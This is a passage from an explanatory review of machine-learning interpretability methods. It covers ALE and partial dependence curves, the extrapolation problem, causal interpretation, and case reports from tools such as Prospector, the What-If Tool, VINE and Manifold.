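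ALE curves can also hide effects that cancel out when averaged. In the earlier example with x and z, half the local effects are positive and half are negative, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. This can happen with real data too. In Apley and Zhu's slides on the method, whether it is a working day ranks last in importance among the bicycle model's features on its own, but second when its interactions, mainly with the hour and the temperature, are included.

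People can also misread an accurate ALE curve. Apley and Zhu warn against taking it as a forecast of what would happen if someone moved one feature across its whole range while holding the others fixed. Each stretch of the curve describes only the patients whose values fall within it, and the curve joins these stretches together. A glucose curve may describe mostly people in their thirties at its left end and mostly people in their seventies at its right end.

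### The dispute over extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch argue that extrapolation explains a family of misleading results, including some from ICE curves and from the shuffling test that Breiman used on the hepatitis records. Extrapolation causes this problem only when the features are related and the model is flexible. For a linear regression fitted by least squares, they prove that the partial dependence and ICE curves are straight lines with the slope of the feature's coefficient, however strongly the features are related. A linear model follows the same rule everywhere, so including impossible patients doesn't distort its curves.

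Flexible models follow no such rule outside their data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 items in which the outcome depended only on x₁ and a little noise, while x₂ closely followed x₁ but had no influence. Near the data, the forest's scores depended on x₁. In the empty corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, each tree has no training items and predicts the average outcome of a group at the edge of the data. Some trees use a group with high outcomes and others a group with low ones, depending on which feature they split. The forest averages these trees, so its scores in the corner wrongly depend on x₂.

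Neural networks failed in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on this kind of data, the networks made similar predictions near the data but different ones away from it. Part of a curve's shape therefore depends on which network training happened to produce.

In a larger simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. For both forests and neural networks, the shuffling test ranked these two above three other features with the same weight. It often ranked them above a feature with a weight 20% larger. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct. More data reduced the error for strongly related features but did not remove it, even with 5,000 items.

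To measure a feature's importance, Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. Breiman took a similar precaution by retraining his forests, so his conclusion about the hepatitis data did not depend only on shuffling.

Curves are harder to repair. One option is to draw each ICE curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible for that patient, but someone has to estimate those values. Averaging only the solid parts would credit one feature with the effects of another, as the marginal plot does. Another option is to fit an additive model to the black box's predictions and plot its terms. This avoids extrapolation, but the additive model is a surrogate and, as Rudin objects, may not match the original.

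Apley and Zhu acknowledge that partial dependence recovers the shape of a factor in a product even when the features are related, whereas ALE does so only when they are independent. In the example where the model returns x₁ × x₂, the score is proportional to x₁ for any fixed x₂, so the partial dependence curve is a straight line, while the ALE curve bends upwards. They doubt that this is always an advantage, because if two related features both average zero, the partial dependence of their product is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is a parabola. They call the debate about which is better "largely academic", because when the interaction is this strong, nobody should interpret either curve without looking at both features together.

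Investigators may also want to know how a model behaves outside its data, and *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes this among the uses of single-feature curves. Individual ICE curves or probing work better for this than an average that mixes ordinary patients with impossible ones.

ALE can fail as well, because even a small step can move an item outside the data. If the x₁ × x₂ model now adds 10 whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, real predictions again stay the same, because the two features are equal in every real item. But moving an item to the upper edge of its interval makes x₁ greater than x₂, and moving it to the lower edge does not, so every interval adds about 10 to the curve. With 10 intervals the uncentred curve ends at about 100.5, and with 100 intervals at about 1,000.5. Partial dependence reaches only 10.5. The example is contrived, and Apley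 and Zhu's definition excludes it by requiring the curve to converge as the intervals narrow. But it suggests a quick check, which is to redraw an ALE curve with a different number of intervals and see whether it changes much.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) find extrapolation errors in all but trivial approaches to measuring a feature's importance. They propose three alternatives, including restricted designs for ALE plots, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

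ALE requires choices that partial dependence does not. Intervals that are too narrow make the local effects noisy, while intervals that are too wide hide detail and extrapolate further. ALE also needs an order for the feature's values, which is a problem for categories such as blood group. Partial dependence needs no order because it writes each category into every row.

### When a curve describes cause and effect

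Angelini and colleagues write that partial dependence "expresses causality between the features and the prediction". This is true of the model, since overwriting the glucose value changes the score. But doctors usually want to know whether fewer patients would develop diabetes if the hospital lowered their glucose, which is a different question.

Under certain conditions, a partial dependence curve can estimate what the average outcome would be if everyone had a glucose of v. The standard calculation in causal inference, *back-door adjustment*, estimates the expected outcome for people with a glucose of v and other characteristics c, then averages this over the characteristics of the whole population. If the model's score f(v, c) is a good estimate of that expected outcome, averaging the score in the same way gives the partial dependence at v. *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques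 for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) notes in its review of the method that Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie extended partial dependence to causal questions.

The adjustment works only if the other features include every common cause of the feature and the outcome. The hospital's model fails this condition for blood-pressure tablets. Doctors prescribe the tablets to people with high blood pressure, who often have a higher risk of diabetes anyway, and the model has no feature for blood pressure. Its predicted risk may well rise when someone changes "no tablets" to "tablets", but this would not show that the tablets cause diabetes.

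For the curve to show a causal effect, the other features must also not include anything that the feature affects. Gaining weight can raise a person's glucose. The partial dependence curve for body mass index leaves each patient's glucose as it is, so it omits any harm that extra weight does by raising glucose. A doctor who read the curve causally would underestimate the benefit of losing weight.

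Finally, the data must contain people of every relevant kind at each value of the feature. Partial dependence sets every patient's glucose to 140 and keeps their other characteristics, because the causal question is about giving everyone that value. If no patients of some kind had a glucose near 140, the model has to extrapolate to score them, and any error in those scores carries into the causal estimate.

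A hospital cannot check these conditions from the model's inputs and outputs alone. They depend on how the data came about, so it needs medical knowledge to judge them. ALE involves less guesswork but relies on the same assumptions about common causes and consequences. Its curve describes only small changes near each patient's current value.

Researchers can also estimate a causal effect first and then draw curves of the estimate. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, used data from a large American study of high-school students to estimate how much an advanced mathematics course changes each student's chance of going on to a four-year college. Their causal claim assumes, among other things, that the data include every common cause of taking the course and going to college. They plotted the estimates with ALE because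 family income, earlier grades and type of school are rarely independent.

Pan and colleagues used ALE to split each estimate into parts that a family could follow. In their illustration, which uses a predicted probability instead of a causal effect, a student's chance of enrolling is 0.31: an average of 0.23, plus 0.09 for strong earlier results in mathematics, minus 0.02 for low family income, plus 0.01 that the curves leave unexplained. The study found that the course most benefited the students who were least likely to enrol. Pan and colleagues also trained a small language model to put such results into words. In simulations with a realistic estimator, almost all the remaining error came from the estimator, so even a curve that describes a model accurately can mislead about the world if the model is poor.

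### Finding the curves worth looking at

A model with many features has more curves than anyone will study. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which gives 46 single-feature curves and 1,035 pairs of features. On a 20-by-20 grid with 2,000 patients, one pair needs 800,000 predictions and all the pairs need 828 million, which would take more than nine days at 1,000 predictions a second. Angelini and colleagues add that people can hold only about three to seven objects in visual short-term memory.

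Inouye and colleagues automate the search by formally defining what makes a plot interesting and selecting plots that fit the definition. Their method also lets several features change together. In the example where x₁ always equals x₂, a plot that changes both would follow the real items along the diagonal and show their true scores, v². For the hospital, one such plot might raise body mass index and glucose together, as often happens in real patients.

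Another approach is to divide the items into groups and draw a curve for each group. Angelini and colleagues describe earlier methods that group items by the values of related features or by how uncertain the estimated curve is. They propose grouping items by the trend of their curves instead. Their prototype, W4SP, displays rough results first and then refines them, and users can direct the calculation towards the features and ranges that interest them. Eleven researchers in machine learning and explainable AI assessed whether the framework would reduce the known problems of partial dependence.

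Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2025) built PDPilot, the most developed recent tool, for people who work in Jupyter, a notebook program that combines code and results. PDPilot displays a page of ICE plots, which users can rank by importance and filter by feature or by the shape of the curve. It also clusters similar lines within each plot.

According to PDPilot's documentation, the program by default calculates each curve at 20 evenly spaced values and tries between two and five clusters. It labels each partial dependence curve positive, negative or mixed, and users can adjust how readily it applies the "mixed" label. Before clustering, it replaces each ICE curve with the differences between neighbouring points, so it groups curves by shape and ignores their height. Two patients with very different risks can therefore be in the same cluster if their risks change with glucose in the same way.

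In the model with x and z, 20 values of x between −1 and 1 give 19 steps of about 0.105 each. The differences are all +0.105 for items with z = 1 and −0.105 for items with z = 0. Clustering would therefore separate the two groups perfectly, even though their average curve is flat. A ranking based only on the height of the average curve would put x last, so a tool needs to examine the individual lines as well.

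Users have to find out what the items in a cluster have in common. PDPilot helps by highlighting those items in every other plot and drawing two histograms above each plot, one for the whole data set and one for the cluster. In the example, the histogram for z would show that one cluster contains only items with z = 1. The pattern is rarely this clear in real data, and several features may differ between the clusters. Because the program looks for at least two clusters by default, it can divide lines that are nearly parallel, so users have to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

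*PDPilot* evaluates its tool by studying how seven machine learning practitioners used the ranking, filtering and clustering to analyse a model. A study of this size is enough to learn how practitioners work with such a tool and where they run into difficulty, but it is too small to measure how often the tool leads people to correct conclusions, or whether they would do as well with a plain set of partial dependence plots.

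## Case reports: editing one record and watching the prediction change

A curve describes a model over a range of values, but people's questions often start with one case. A doctor may ask why this patient scored 0.34, or what would lower the score. Prospector, built by researchers at New York University and IBM, and Google's What-If Tool let users answer such questions by editing a record and seeing the new prediction. Both teams published accounts of what people learned from using the tools.

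### Prospector's sliders and suggestions

Predictive models are usually reported as a list of the top features and their weights, according to slides about Prospector on the website of the FDA, the US drug regulator. Such a list might rank glucose first without showing whether risk rises steadily with glucose or jumps at one level, and it can't be used to test hypotheses. Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) offer Prospector as a more informative alternative in *Interacting with Predictions*.

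Prospector's screen for a single patient lists the features, each with a bar covering its range of values. The colour at each point on the bar shows the risk that the model predicts for that value. The bar amounts to the patient's ICE curve with colour in place of height, so many features fit into one scrolling list. A circular marker sits at the patient's actual value, and the prediction changes immediately when the user drags it. Values known to be impossible are grey, and a marker dragged onto them snaps back to the last possible value. This check treats each feature separately, so it prevents an impossible glucose level but still allows an impossible combination of age and weight.

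Users can sort the list by the model's own feature weights, if it has any. They can also sort it by two measures that need only predictions, *local importance* and *impactful changes*. A patent by the same three researchers, IBM's *Identifying and ranking risk factors using trained predictive models*, explains the calculation:

1. List every value of each feature that occurs in the database.
2. For one patient, make a copy of the record for each listed value, changing only that feature.
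3. Run the model on all the copies. Four features with 50 values each need 200 predictions.
4. For each copy, multiply the size of the change in the score by a weight that shrinks as the new value moves away from the patient's own.
5. For each feature, suggest the value with the largest product.

If v₀ is the patient's own value, v the new one and σ the feature's standard deviation across all patients, the product is

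|f(v) − f(v₀)| × 1/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−(v − v₀)² / 2σ²).

The last two factors form a bell curve centred on the patient's own value. For the 58-year-old with a glucose of 118 and a score of 0.34, suppose σ is 25 mg/dL. The table leaves out 1/(σ√(2π)), which is the same in every row.

| New glucose | New score | Change in score | Bell-curve weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.085 |
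| 140 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.081 |
| 180 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.012 |

The formula picks 95 from these three values. Moving to 180 would change the score twice as much, but the formula gives such a distant value very little weight. A program can look only for changes that lower the risk, or only for changes that raise it, by using the signed difference instead of its absolute value.

The constant 1/(σ√(2π)) makes no difference within one feature, but it matters when a program ranks features against each other. Switching the glucose records from mg/dL to mmol/L would make σ 18 times smaller and the product for glucose 18 times larger, although the patient and the model would be the same. A program that used the formula as printed would therefore have to put all the features on a common scale first. Each suggestion also changes only one feature, so if glucose and body mass index interact,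 following two suggestions together may lower the score by more or less than the separate results imply.

### The dip at the average glucose value

The best-known finding with Prospector came from a curve for a whole set of patients. Krause and colleagues' workshop paper shows the partial dependence of predicted diabetes risk on glucose. The curve has a valley at the average glucose value, where the model predicts a low risk, instead of simply rising with glucose. The histogram of the data, which Prospector draws under each curve, showed that most patients had the average value.

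Laboratory results do not normally cluster at one value. These did because many patients had no glucose result, and their missing entries had been filled in with the average, a practice called *imputation*. The value therefore gave no information about those patients' blood.

Replacing missing values with the mean can produce a valley, as in this invented example. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients never had the test, and that 10% of them develop diabetes. The other 300 average 110 mg/dL. Twenty of them measured close to 110, and five of those twenty, or 25%, develop diabetes. Once the missing values are filled in with 110, the data contain 720 patients at about 110, of whom 75, or about 10%, develop diabetes. Patients with measured values of 105 or 115 still have a rate near 25%. A flexible model fitted to these records will learn a narrow valley at 110.

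The valley is right for untested patients, whose glucose is imputed as 110, but wrong for a patient whose glucose really is 110. Accuracy on held-out data would hardly reveal this error, because most held-out patients recorded at 110 are also untested.

The valley could also spoil Prospector's suggestions. If the 58-year-old's score fell to 0.15 at a glucose of 110, the change would be 0.19 and the weight 0.95. Their product, 0.18, is more than twice the product for a glucose of 95, so the tool would recommend a small drop in glucose to a value where the low score is an artefact of record-keeping. A search for small changes with large effects will tend to find such valleys wherever a model has them. A user who saw the same odd suggestion for many patients would have a reason to look at the curve.

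Krause and colleagues say that imputation can explain the valley, and the histogram makes this very plausible. A firmer test would be to retrain the model with a separate feature for "not tested" and see whether the valley disappears, but the workshop paper doesn't report doing this. As with the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia records, explaining the valley required knowing how the data were produced. For a fuller evaluation, Krause, Perer and Ng worked with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from medical records.

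### The What-If Tool and its distance rule

Before Google released the What-If Tool, testing a hypothetical case "often means writing custom, one-off code", according to Google Research's launch post, *The What-If Tool*. The tool replaces that code with a visual interface. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain in *The What-If Tool* that it needs only a trained model and a sample of data. On a standard laptop, it could handle about 100,000 table rows or about 2,000 small images.

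The user clicks on an item, then changes, adds or deletes a value and runs the model again. The screen shows the new score with the size and direction of the change. Users can duplicate an item to compare several small edits side by side, and can load two models at once to see where their predictions differ.

When a model refuses someone a loan, the tool can also search the loaded data for the most similar person to whom the model grants one. Wexler and colleagues call this person the nearest *counterfactual*, and warn that the word has a different meaning in research on causation. Because the tool picks a real item, it never produces an impossible person. But the closest real item may differ by more than was needed to change the prediction, and a different sample may contain a closer one.

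To measure similarity, the tool calculates a distance for each feature and combines the distances:

- For a numeric feature, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation in the whole data set.
- For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the values match. If they differ, it is the probability that two randomly chosen items would have the same value.
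- The default total, the L1 norm, is the sum of these distances. Users can choose the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose the hospital follows up everyone with a score of at least 0.30. Patient A, with 0.34, is above this threshold, and patients B and C are below it. The standard deviations are 10 years for age, 25 mg/dL for glucose and 5 for body mass index. If 30% of patients take blood-pressure tablets, two random patients match on that feature with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.

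| | A | B | C | Distance A–B | Distance A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 53 | 58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Glucose | 118 | 98 | 83 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Body mass index | 31 | 30 | 31 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Tablets | no | yes | no | 0.58 | 0 |
| Score | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.20 | | |
| Total, L1 | | | | 2.08 | 1.40 |
| Total, L2 | | | | 1.13 | 1.40 |

With the default setting, C is the nearest counterfactual and the comparison points to glucose alone. With the L2 norm, which penalises one large difference more than several small ones, B is the nearest and the comparison points to all four features. The model only determines which records are eligible, not how far away they are, so neither result is a fact about the model.

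### The census example

Wexler and colleagues demonstrated the tool on census records with two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They loaded 500 test records and picked a person on whom the models disagreed. The linear model put this person in the high-income group, while the network gave a score of only 0.336.

The person had a capital gain of $3,411. When Wexler and colleagues changed it to $20,000 and ran the network again, the score rose to 0.991, so both models now predicted a high income. This suggests that larger gains mean a higher score, although the nearest counterfactual, a similar person whom the network placed in the high-income group, had a capital gain of $0. That person was also slightly younger and worked longer hours.

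The network's curve for capital gain resolves the contradiction. Small gains lower the score and large gains raise it, but a gain of zero does not lower it as a small gain does. The linear model's curve can only rise or fall steadily, so it cannot show this pattern. The distribution of the data helps explain why zero differs from a small gain. 90% of people had a capital gain of zero, and the rest ranged up to about $100,000, so zero is too common to be a strong indicator of income.

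The distance rule probably contributed too. A few very large gains make the standard deviation large, so a difference of $3,411 adds little to the distance between two people.

The example also shows why a user should combine the methods. A single edit tested one new value and would have suggested a simple upward trend. The counterfactual changed three features together, so it could not isolate the effect of any one. The curve varied capital gain alone over its range, but by default the tool tests only ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest observed. On a range of 0 to $100,000, these are about $11,000 apart, too coarse to show a dip just above zero. Users can set a narrower range by hand.

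### Three cases from users

**The missing feature.** A machine learning researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how the features affected a model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test items, edited some by hand and then looked at the curves for individual items, which Wexler and colleagues call partial dependence plots. The researcher had expected one feature to matter a great deal, but its curve was completely flat for every item examined. A search of the code revealed a bug, present for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the model in production.

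A flat average would not have justified this suspicion, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as in the earlier example with x and z. One item's curve involves no averaging, so if it is flat, the feature has no effect on that item's prediction at any of the values tried.

The inference still rests on a sample. If a feature mattered for only 5% of items, 20 randomly chosen items would all have flat curves 36% of the time, and 100 items would do so 0.6% of the time. Flat curves also don't show why a feature has no effect. The model may have learned to ignore it because it was useless, so the researcher needed the code to find the reason.

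Reading the trained model's weights might even have misled the researcher. The feature was missing only in deployment, so training could have given it large weights that had no effect on the model's predictions once deployed. Probing the deployed model tested every step from input to prediction, including the faulty one.

A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement and the time between them. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the outcomes in each training set against the initial measurements, and in the older set the outcome was nearly always higher than the initial measurement. The code that prepared the older set had swapped the first and last measurements. If a patient's reading had fallen from 80 to 70, the model learned to predict 80 from 70.

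The error rates had looked reasonable because the same code prepared the training, validation and test data. In the engineer's words, "The model was just solving a different problem." The clue came from comparing two models and then from the data, and editing single records contributed little.

Students at MIT studied stop-and-frisk practices in Boston using data on over 150,000 police encounters from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person, using features such as age, race, gender, criminal record, place, time and the officer's identity. They edited encounters with scores near 0.5 and looked up their nearest counterfactuals. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. The students concluded that age, gender and race mattered, as they had expected, but the officer mattered most.

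The distance rule weakens that last step. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, two random encounters would share an officer with a probability of 1/500, so changing the officer would add only 0.002 to the distance. Changing a feature with two values, such as gender in these records, adds at least 0.5. The search will therefore favour encounters with another officer over encounters with a person of another gender, regardless of how the model uses either feature.

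The flipped predictions show that the officer, perhaps together with the date and time, could change the model's answer. To rank the features, the students would have had to compare how far the score moved when they edited each one, which Wexler and colleagues do not report.

The students also used the model as a stand-in for the police department, but a linear classifier may rely on different things from the officers it imitates. Rudin found the same error in ProPublica's study of COMPAS. The students' finding that the model disadvantaged Asian people significantly and Black people slightly may therefore not be true of the department.

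### How much weight the cases can bear

The two engineering cases are the stronger evidence because developers confirmed the faults in the code, independently of the tool. They show that people have found long-standing bugs by looking at inputs and outputs, including some that had not shown up in ordinary error rates.

The case reports do not establish how often the tool succeeds. Wexler and colleagues, who built it, chose three successes and do not count the users who found nothing or pursued a false lead. Nor did anyone try to find the same bugs by simpler means. A log of the values reaching the deployed model would probably have exposed the missing feature, and the plot that revealed the swapped measurements did not require a model. Wexler and colleagues say that users often made discoveries in systems they had already analysed with other tools. This is some evidence for the tool, although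 a second careful look with any tool might have found some of the same problems.

Failures are easier to see in the account of the tool's development. Google's team tested early versions with four teams and eight individuals inside the company. Participants thought aloud while exploring their own models, used the tool at work for two to three weeks and then gave interviews. Five novices later brought their own data to a workshop, and more than 70 people came to a public session at Harvard.

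The team had hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users need a trained model and a data set to start, and in practice the audience narrowed to people with some experience of machine learning. Partial dependence plots and counterfactuals were new even to many of them, so the team added extensive explanations to the screens.

The tool lets people move the *threshold*, the score above which a prediction counts as positive. With separate thresholds for men and women, for example, a user can make the census models predict high incomes equally often for both. At first, moving a threshold rearranged all the items on the screen. Users found the constant motion and delays confusing and persuaded the team to remove this feature, although designers usually recommend it. They were much more satisfied with a stable table of errors and a chart of error rates.

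### Whether people still use these tools

In December 2019 Google moved the What-If Tool from TensorBoard to its own code repository (Wexler, 2019, *What-If Tool code moved to its own repo (out of TensorBoard)*). Development has slowed since. RepositoryStats, which tracks open-source projects, lists version 1.8.1 of October 2021 as the latest release. A similar index, Ecosyste.ms, showed 91 open issues in May 2025 and no change to the code since September 2024. Google has not archived the project, and Google PAIR, the research group behind it, still lists the tool on its *Tools & Platforms* page. Anyone who adopts it now will probably have to fix compatibility problems without much help.

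The same page lists a more general tool for interpreting and debugging many types of model. For tabular data, the notebook tool in *PDPilot* is more recent, but its users start from pages of curves for many items, whereas users of Prospector and the What-If Tool can start from one person's record. A few lines of code are enough to edit a record and rerun the model, but they don't provide the histogram beside the curve or the nearest real case with a different outcome. Those displays gave the explanation in the glucose and census examples.

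## Case reports: showing many features at once

The missing feature and the dip in glucose both appeared in curves for a single feature. Other patterns involve several features together, and even a model with 25 features has 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three, more than anyone will study. Tools for the third mode therefore summarise most of these combinations instead of displaying each one, which loses some information.

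### One number for each pair

One way to shorten the list is to score every pair for interaction and look only at the highest scores. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed the *H statistic* for this. If two features do not interact, the partial dependence on both together is the sum of their two separate curves. For features x and z, H² is the share of the joint variation that this sum misses:

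H² = Σ [PDₓ,z(xᵢ, zᵢ) − PDₓ(xᵢ) − PDz(zᵢ)]² / Σ [PDₓ,z(xᵢ, zᵢ)]²

The sums run over all items i, and every partial dependence is shifted to average zero.

In the earlier example, the model returns x when z is 1 and −x when z is 0. The curve for x is flat at zero, and so is the curve for z, because x averages zero. With only two features, the joint partial dependence is the model itself. The numerator and denominator are then both the sum of squared predictions, so H = 1. A model that returned x + z would have H = 0.

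H does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose a larger model returns 10w plus 0.01 times the output of the example, where w is a third feature. H for x and z is still 1, although together they move the prediction by at most 0.01 in either direction. Friedman and Popescu point out this limitation and suggest dividing by the variance of all the predictions when only influential interactions matter. H also does not show the shape of the interaction or where in the data it occurs.

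They tested the method on 5,000 simulated items with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three of the eight acted jointly, two more interacted as a pair, and the statistics identified both groups. Because H is rarely exactly zero, they trained new models on ten artificial data sets without interactions to estimate how high it would be by chance. This step requires the training data and the training procedure, so someone who can only query a model cannot do it.

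Friedman and Popescu also warn about closely related features. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a model can fit an outcome that depends on x₁² by using x₁ × x₂ instead. A high H would then reflect an interaction that is in the model but not in the real relationship.

The calculation is slow as well. With 2,000 patients, one pair takes 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million predictions, so 300 pairs take 1.2 billion predictions, or about two weeks at 1,000 a second. Using a random sample of 100 patients cuts this to 50 minutes but makes the scores noisier.

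### Groups that respond differently

*VINE* presents a tool that keeps the shape of an interaction. For each feature, the tool works as follows:

1. Draw an ICE curve for every item and cluster the curves by their slopes.
2. For each cluster, find the single yes/no question about a feature that best separates its items from all the others. This question becomes the cluster's label.
3. Merge clusters whose labels are nearly the same.
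4. Draw the average curve of each cluster in colour, with the overall partial dependence curve in black.

Users of PDPilot have to work out what the items in a cluster have in common, whereas VINE suggests an explanation. In the example with x and z, VINE would draw one rising line and one falling line and label them by the value of z.

On the bicycle-hire data, the overall curve for the hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE added a separate curve for weekends and holidays, when predicted rentals rise more gently. It also showed that rentals rise especially sharply on warm winter days, which an analyst might not have thought to check.

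Another of its groups, spring days between July and December, was an artefact. The model predicted unusually few rentals for these days, which cannot exist. The tool had created them by changing the month without changing the season. *VINE* presents this as a useful debugging result because it shows that one of the two features is redundant. But the tool labels impossible groups in the same way as real ones, and most impossible groups are harder to recognise than this one.

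In tests on three data sets, 60% to 66% of the labels used one of the three features that interacted most strongly according to H. Choosing features at random would have given 23% to 30%. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because H and VINE both rely on partial dependence and can make the same extrapolation errors. A label with one condition also cannot describe a group defined by two, such as people over 65 who take tablets.

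### Class Signatures

Class Signatures, the tool that Krause and colleagues built for the third mode, groups whole items instead of curves. It is meant for data with many yes/no features and a yes/no outcome, such as which medications patients received and whether the hospital admitted them. It has four steps:

1. **Model.** Train a classifier that gives every patient a prediction score.
2. **Contrast.** The user sets two thresholds, perhaps 0.8 and 0.2, and the tool drops every patient whose score lies between them. Accuracy curves beside the display help the user choose.
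3. **Cluster.** Group patients with similar medications, handling the high scorers and the low scorers separately.
4. **Rank.** Calculate how well each medication distinguishes a group from the other groups.

In the resulting chart, each column is a group and each row is a medication. A bar extending right from the middle shows the percentage of the group who took the medication, and a bar extending left shows the percentage who did not. The colours in the bars show how many of these patients the hospital actually admitted. A darker background means that the medication distinguishes the group more clearly. A user who sees a dark row with a long bar to the right might form a rule such as "patients on this antibiotic usually stay in hospital".

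The contrast step removes the patients about whom the model is least certain, so the chart cannot help explain those predictions. The bars also show each medication separately. If half of a group takes drug A and half takes drug B, the bars look identical whether the same patients take both or every patient takes exactly one.

A larger problem is that the groups come from similarities between patients, and the model contributes only the score. If most patients on an antibiotic also receive a drip, the drip's row may be dark even if the model ignores drips. The team later concluded that grouping by prediction scores alone mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than the model's decisions.

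### Grouping patients by explanation

In *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) group patients by the features that determined their predictions. A program finds these features by removing drugs from a patient's record one at a time, each time choosing the drug whose removal changes the score most, until the prediction flips. The removed drugs are the patient's *explanation*.

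Suppose the model predicts admission when the score is above 0.53, and a patient on three drugs scores 0.80. Removing furosemide, a heart-failure drug, lowers the score to 0.62, and removing either of the other drugs instead lowers it less. Also removing the antibiotic vancomycin lowers the score to 0.45, below the threshold, so the explanation is furosemide and vancomycin.

The main screen has one row for each explanation, showing how many patients share it, how many of the predictions for them were right, and how their odds of admission compare with everyone else's. Users can open a row to see the individual patients and all their drugs. Rivelo, an earlier tool by some of the same researchers, also grouped items by their explanations, but it was meant to find the features that a model commonly uses.

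These explanations are easy to misread. If a model predicts admission only when two drugs occur together, removing either one flips the prediction, so the explanation lists only one drug. If either drug is enough, the method has to remove both, so the explanation lists both. A reader could assume that one drug is enough in the first case and that both are needed in the second. The method never adds drugs, so it cannot show that a prediction depends on a drug the patient did not receive.

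The case study took place in the emergency department of NYU Langone Medical Center. Admitted patients waited about two hours for a bed, and the hospital wanted to predict admissions early enough to prepare a bed in time. The first data set had 5,980 patients and 398 medications, and a neural network reached an AUC of 0.80 on patients not used in training.

The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the fluid in a drip, and many of the predictions in that row were wrong. The model predicted that patients would be admitted if they received it with other drugs and sent home if they received it alone. Doctors on the team found this plausible, because a drip mostly supports other treatment and reveals little by itself. The model also did badly on patients who had received a contrast agent for a scan, because the outcome depended on what the scan would show.

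The team therefore collected a larger data set of 154,580 patients that included diagnoses. Without the diagnoses, the best AUC fell to 0.68. The display showed 62,776 patients with no medication, 11,394 of whom the hospital had admitted, which suggested a recording error. When the team excluded these patients, the AUC returned to 0.80.

Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but diagnoses replaced medications in almost all the explanations. Doctors make the final diagnosis at about the same time as they decide on admission, so the model had become little more than a table of admission rates for each diagnosis, and its predictions would come too late to prepare a bed. Krause and colleagues judged the less accurate model, without the diagnoses, more useful.

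The study is good evidence that explanations can reveal a problem that is not visible in accuracy figures, though a list of the most important features would probably have revealed it too. The doctor and the machine learning expert in the study were co-authors, so it does not show how well outsiders would use the tool. The method works only with yes/no features and outcomes, and computing the explanations can take hours.

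### Comparing models where they disagree

*Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool from Uber that shows where several models differ. The tool draws a grid of scatterplots in which each row compares two models and each column is a possible answer. Each point is one item. Its distance from the centre along each axis is one model's score for that answer, and its direction shows whether that model chose the answer. Items on which the models agree therefore lie in two opposite corners, and items on which they disagree lie in the other two. Colour shows whether the answer was correct.

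The user selects a cluster of points, such as items that one model confidently got wrong and the other got right. A table then shows how often each feature occurs in these items and in the rest of the data, and ranks the features by the difference.

In one case, a data scientist compared 12 models that predicted which of three authors had written a passage from a horror story. The two best, a neural network and a simple model based on word counts, had nearly the same overall error. She selected passages that the network had confidently but wrongly attributed to H. P. Lovecraft. The most frequent word in them was "old", which was also common in Lovecraft's own passages. She considered giving the word less weight, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether that helped.

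In a second case, a user predicting bicycle rentals selected the hours for which the two best models both guessed too high and those for which both guessed too low. The two sets differed most in time of day, temperature and wind speed. With new features based on these differences, the error fell from 0.357 to 0.341. The final model also combined several earlier ones, so the new features may not account for all of the improvement.

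Manifold never sends the models new inputs, so it can show that a word is common among the mistakes but not that the word caused them. Zhang and colleagues say that users must verify such explanations by changing the model. The table also lists features one at a time, so it can miss mistakes that happen only when two features occur together.

The designers had tried putting all the models in one chart, but users found it had too much to compare. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and users can cut these to 11 by comparing one model with each of the others. Ten Uber practitioners agreed that the paired view helped them find suspicious items. Two were confused by the axes at first because a point could appear to have a negative probability.

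### Many features for one prediction: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP summarise how all the features contribute to a single prediction. LIME fits a simple surrogate to the model's scores for altered copies of one item. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin make the copies of a text by deleting random words, and limit the surrogate to K words. One classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The surrogate leaves out every word beyond the K selected, and all interactions between words. It can also fit badly where the model's scores curve sharply, although users can measure the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process also introduces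 uncertainty.

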